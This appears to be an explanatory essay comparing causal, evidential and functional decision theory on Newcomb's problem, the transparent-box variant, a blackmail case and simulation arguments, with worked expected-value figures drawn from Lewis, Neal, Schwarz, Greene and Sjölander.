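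Topper argues that every decision theory requires the agent to consider acts it won't perform. To choose the best act, the agent must ask what would happen if its function returned each available option. CDT changes the least about the world in these hypotheticals, EDT changes the most, and FDT falls in between. The hypotheticals are easier to construct under CDT because the agent can suppose that its hand reached for the other box without supposing that the mathematics is different.

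A programmer deciding which agent to build can avoid impossible suppositions by comparing different programs. Each program has its own actual output, and the programmer can run the predictor on each one to see whether it fills the box. Impossible suppositions return once the chosen program is running and reasons about its own output. The programmer faces them too, if the programmer is itself a deterministic program deciding what to build.

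## Does ending up richer show that the strategy was rational?

Both sides agree that one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, but they disagree about whether this counts against two-boxing. Some philosophers judge a theory of rational choice by how well its followers do. Others think a person can choose perfectly and still end up poor if somebody gave them worse options.

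### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, 99 in 100 one-boxers leave with $1,000,000, and 99 in 100 two-boxers leave with $1,000. A two-boxer can work this out beforehand and has no reason to expect to be the exception, so taking both boxes looks like choosing to end up poorer.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. A typical two-boxer faced an empty opaque box, so the most they could get was $1,000, and they took it. A typical one-boxer could have taken $1,001,000 but left $1,000 behind.

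Two-boxers can therefore tell every one-boxer, "You could have done better." Neal discusses how the philosopher Arif Ahmed tries to use this complaint against CDT. In Ahmed's version, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, a CDT agent will bet that the prediction was right.

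Suppose the agent foresees this bet and takes one box. It ends up with $125 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and loses $75 otherwise. If it had taken both boxes and bet that the forecast was wrong, it would have gained $175 in the first case and lost $25 in the second, which is $50 better either way. Ahmed concludes that "you could have done better" can't favour CDT over EDT. Neal answers that nobody could build the predictor this case needs, because many people who reason causally would keep changing their minds, and their final choices would be too erratic to forecast without simulating their thoughts.

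Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments for leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent. Their argument from utility is that FDT agents end up richer.

They also argue from the value of information. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off. But with a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent does $979,000 worse when it can see the boxes, so it would pay up to that much for a blindfold, whereas an FDT agent would pay nothing for one.

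This second argument counts against EDT but not against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so it wouldn't pay for one. The case against CDT has to rest on the difference in winnings.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, agrees with people persuaded by the one-boxers' wealth that success should decide between theories, but denies that it vindicates EDT. EDT's followers get rich when the box is opaque but stay poor when it is transparent. Somebody who one-boxes in both versions could ask them why they aren't rich, just as one-boxers ask two-boxers. Greene wants a "success-first" theory, whose followers do well in both versions and keep outperforming followers of other theories in other problems.

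Greene thinks a decision theorist should work like a scientist testing a drug, by finding out what happens to people who use a theory instead of deriving it from axioms. One model for this is the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. In one example, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and choosing at random would win half the time. In practice, most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling held that the rule that works best is rational because it works best, whatever the reasoning behind it.

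Greene's experiments are thought experiments, because the description of a problem already determines who would win. The theorist still has to decide what to vary. Greene illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday, a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it.

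If the experiment varies the act and holds the bank balance fixed, everyone who accepts ends up $1,000 richer than if they had refused. If it instead varies the decision theory, and the psychologist examines each kind of person before Friday, people whose theory tells them to refuse tend to get the million. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a one-boxer can keep the causal approach to rationality and apply it to theories instead of acts.

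Agents often have mistaken or incomplete beliefs, and many philosophers think that rationality depends on those beliefs rather than on the facts. Greene responds by constructing a situation that removes the effects of inaccuracies in the agent's beliefs, then working out how each theory does on average.

A causal decision theorist can accept the results of both experiments. Someone facing the psychologist on Monday can choose whether to accept the bill, but not which theory they followed on Friday. Greene's account explains why the two sides get different answers, but it still needs a reason why the person on Monday should act on the results of the experiment about theories.

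### Schwarz's blackmail case

Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT gives absurd advice about blackmail. In his example, Donald has done something that would ruin him if it became public. Stormy finds out and can demand hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her as a blackmailer, both suffer. Stormy is extremely good at predicting how people react, and Donald is certain that he will never face this situation again. Schwarz supposes that she demands one dollar and says that of course Donald should pay. According to Schwarz, FDT tells him to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed.

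Schwarz gives no figure for the cost of ruin, so call it L, and call the demand h. Suppose Stormy threatens only people she expects to pay, and her predictions are right with probability q. Payers then face a threat with probability q, and refusers with probability 1 − q.

average loss for payers = q × h

average loss for refusers = (1 − q) × L

Refusing is the better policy when q > L/(L + h). If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the threshold for a one-dollar demand is above 0.999999. An FDT agent would therefore pay the dollar to a blackmailer who is wrong even once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz's example works only if the blackmailer is nearly infallible, but the objection still holds for a less accurate blackmailer if the demand is larger. For $50,000, the threshold is about 0.952, which is below the 99% accuracy used in the table.

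| Policy | Average loss before any threat | Loss once Stormy has made the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $49,500 | $50,000 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

A policy of refusing to pay blackmailers deters nearly all threats and saves $39,500 on average. But a refuser who is threatened anyway loses $950,000 more than a payer would. For that person, Schwarz says, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A defender of FDT can answer that this refuser is the unlucky one in a hundred, and that judging the policy by that person ignores the other 99. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

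Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing a threat or looking at a full transparent box, those who follow CDT do better. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz thinks this wider comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime. Even then, which agents do better depends on their environment, since somebody might offer agents worse options because they follow FDT.

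An engineer could also deter blackmail by changing what the agent wants. If Donald were so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit, refusing would be his best act, and CDT would recommend it. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. This is a practical answer to the charge that CDT agents do badly, but it doesn't help a CDT agent without such pride who meets a reliable blackmailer.

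### Three questions about what is rational

"Is it rational to refuse?" could be asking any of these:

- **Which disposition is best to have?** This compares how people with different dispositions fare on average.
- **Which rule is best to adopt?** This compares the effects of switching to one rule or another at a particular time.
- **Which act is best now?** This compares the acts available, with everything they can't affect held fixed.

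The answers for a full transparent box and for the $50,000 blackmail, both with 99% accuracy, are as follows.

| | Full transparent box | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Best disposition to have | Leave the $1,000 | Refuse |
| Best rule to adopt before the forecast | Leave the $1,000 | Refuse |
| Best rule to adopt after the forecast | Take both boxes | Pay |
| Best act now | Take both boxes | Pay |

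Everyone in the dispute can accept every line of this table. Lewis and Schwarz call the best act rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares call an act rational if the best disposition would lead to it. Parfit combined the two uses when he said that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. Schwarz's students, who defended one-boxing as a commitment, were thinking about which rule to adopt. Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers accepted EDT and many agreed that their argument also applies when the boxes are transparent.

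Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "rational" means. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone with the best disposition should act on it even when a different act would pay more. FDT's defenders say they should, and causal decision theorists say they shouldn't. Comparing winnings can't settle this, because both sides agree about the winnings.

The best disposition to have can also differ from the best rule to adopt, even before the forecast is made. One-boxers may be richer on average for a reason that wouldn't apply to someone who starts one-boxing. This happens with Neal's realistic predictors.

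### A predictor that somebody could build

Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into groups and makes predictions from each group's record. One group might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Height needn't influence anyone's reasoning, as long as it correlates with something that does.

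In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecast the majority choice in each group, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the two figures to be equal, which the predictor can achieve by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It then correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

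Collecting the data would take some dishonesty, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. The predictor has to convince a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem and that its predictions are, say, 80% accurate, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. If it can predict the sample's choices with only 70% accuracy, it tries again with a new sample and a lower claim, until the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve. The predictor can then tell later participants the truth.

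A participant who knows too much can't rely on the predictor's stated accuracy. Neal discusses a story in which a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy student, and that nearly all her classmates take both boxes. She can infer before choosing that her box is empty, so it might as well be transparent. Someone who doesn't know their own group, perhaps because it depends on a gene variant, should still expect the prediction to be right with the stated probability. Private knowledge can undermine that expectation, because a person who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor foresaw it.

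Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of prediction would work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers in Prisoner's Dilemma games. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65% took one box. No such program existed, but a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, since the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

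### Why Neal would take both boxes

Neal's figures for the two groups show why the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is misleading when the predictor works this way. The averages below follow from those figures.

| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (13.9% of boxes full) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small group (all boxes full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everybody | $770,000 | $231,000 |

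One-boxers are much richer on average, but two-boxers are $1,000 richer both among people whose opaque box contains the million and among people whose opaque box is empty. One-boxers do well because most of them are in the first group, which is the smaller one. Someone with an empty box who switches to one-boxing still has an empty box and loses $1,000.

Neal compares this with the smoking lesion. If a non-smoker asks a dying smoker, "If you're so smart, why are you dying?", the smoker can reply, "Because I have the lesion, through no fault of my own." Most philosophers accept this reply. Defenders of EDT often say that their theory also recommends smoking, because the urge to smoke is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more. Neal therefore imagines a lesion that affects how people make decisions instead of how much they want to smoke. Without an urge to reveal the lesion,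 EDT seems to recommend not smoking. Neal thinks that smoking is still the right choice, because abstaining doesn't prevent cancer.

Neal's next case is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every box if most people in the population would take one box, and no boxes otherwise. Suppose you know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you think the two equally likely. If you see yourself as typical, your own choice is evidence about the majority. Given that you take one box, the probability that most people do is

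(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But everyone's box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, even though they expect to leave with less. A defender of EDT could point out that, across many such populations, one-boxers would be richer on average because they would more often live among other one-boxers. Neal considers a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma and replies that people can't choose which group they belong to.

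Neal then returns to individual predictions and imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor might use bowling scores, library loans or church membership, but you don't know which. If you knew how your choice was connected to the forecast, you would do better by taking both boxes, whatever the connection was. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes even though you don't know the connection.

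Ahmed rejects that last step. He was responding to a similar argument by the philosopher John Pollock, in which you can pay $500 for a genetic test that reveals the forecast. Pollock argued that since you would take both boxes whatever the result, you have no reason to pay for the test, or to take one box without it. Ahmed answers that the choices before and after the test are different problems, because your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test. Neal's cases make the causal view more appealing, but they don't prove that evidence of this kind is irrelevant.

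FDT's conclusion about a predictor that uses only bowling scores seems to match Neal's, because a bowling score, like the smoking lesion, doesn't model anyone's decision.

### Measuring a theory across a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory beats another without defining what they are measuring. Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow a theory, for example through education, and scores each theory by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if everybody's decision theory were set to d. This measures which rule is best to adopt.

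Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to choose the act it expects to be best for itself in particular. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, recommends the act with the best average effect across the population. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and each person scores 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average score is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory and knows which kind of person they are, the average is 1. Sjölander suspects that some writers already mean something like personal decision theory when they write "CDT".

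Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if two conditions hold. Agents must have correct beliefs about whatever they have to consider under their theory, and a theory must affect people's utility only through their acts. Under the same conditions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT.

Newcomb's problem can break the condition about acts, because a person's theory may also affect the forecast. Personal decision theory and CDT both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher when

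Δ < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001

EDT has a similar threshold, but it applies to a correlation between acts and forecasts, whereas Δ is the causal effect of a theory on the forecast. An EDT agent one-boxes if the probability of a two-boxing forecast is more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. If forecasts for both groups have the same accuracy q, this difference is 2q − 1, so the agent one-boxes when q > 0.5005.

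In Neal's two-group example, the predictor is 77% accurate and the correlation is 0.54, so an EDT agent one-boxes. But if the predictor looks only at people's groups, and teaching them CDT doesn't move them to another group, Δ is zero despite this correlation, and the population would be $1,000 per person better off with CDT. If the predictor later collected new data, it would find that everyone had started two-boxing, and Δ would rise.

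Sjölander suggests that a person's theory might affect their eye movements, body language and brain activity, which a predictor might observe. If the theory fully determined the forecast, Δ would be 1, and EDT would score $999,000 more than CDT. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act to everybody lead to the same forecasts. On that assumption, FDT would score the same as EDT in the opaque problem, so we couldn't use the measure to choose between them there.

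### If you might be the simulation

A predictor that simulated a person's thoughts would respond to almost any change in how that person decides. Neal recommends taking one box in this case and argues that CDT does too.

The argument rests on Neal's assumption that you couldn't tell, while deciding, whether you were the real participant or a conscious simulation. If you are real, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. With one simulation, Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the expected causal benefit of one-boxing is

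½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

One-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1,000/1,001,000, or 1 in 1,001. EDT also recommends one-boxing, with an expected benefit of $999,000 × q. With a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the causal figure, because an EDT agent also takes its choice as evidence that its counterpart will one-box.

The argument works only if a simulated person cares what happens to the real one. A simulation that will stop existing soon after it chooses might not care. Neal thinks this indifference would be bizarre, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. If simulations aren't conscious, you know that you aren't one, and Neal again advises taking both boxes.

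One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since your choice may come before the predictor fills the box. Neal accepts that this is a reasonable way to read the rules, but then doubts that a nearly perfect predictor is possible. Neal argues that, either way, the strong intuition that one should take one box from a nearly perfect predictor can't be used to support EDT over CDT.

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* applies the same idea to transparent boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent once with a full box and once with an empty one, there are two simulated agents and one real one, so the post puts the agent's chance of being simulated at two thirds. Neal's figure is one half because Neal's case has only one simulation. The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, two standard rules for reasoning about which observer one is, both give two thirds here.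 They give different answers for the "1.5" procedure, in which the predictor runs the second simulation only if it needs to.

A two-thirds chance of being simulated makes one-boxing worthwhile only if the simulated choice is likely enough to affect whether the box is filled. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty unless both simulated agents take one box. An agent that sees a full box and is certain that its counterpart will take both boxes on seeing an empty one can't change the result by one-boxing, so CDT still recommends taking both. If the agent thinks its counterpart has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of one-boxing, CDT recommends taking one box.

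The argument also gives a CDT agent no reason to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The driver judges the traveller by face and voice, so a traveller who reaches the city has no reason to think they might be a simulation in the driver's head.
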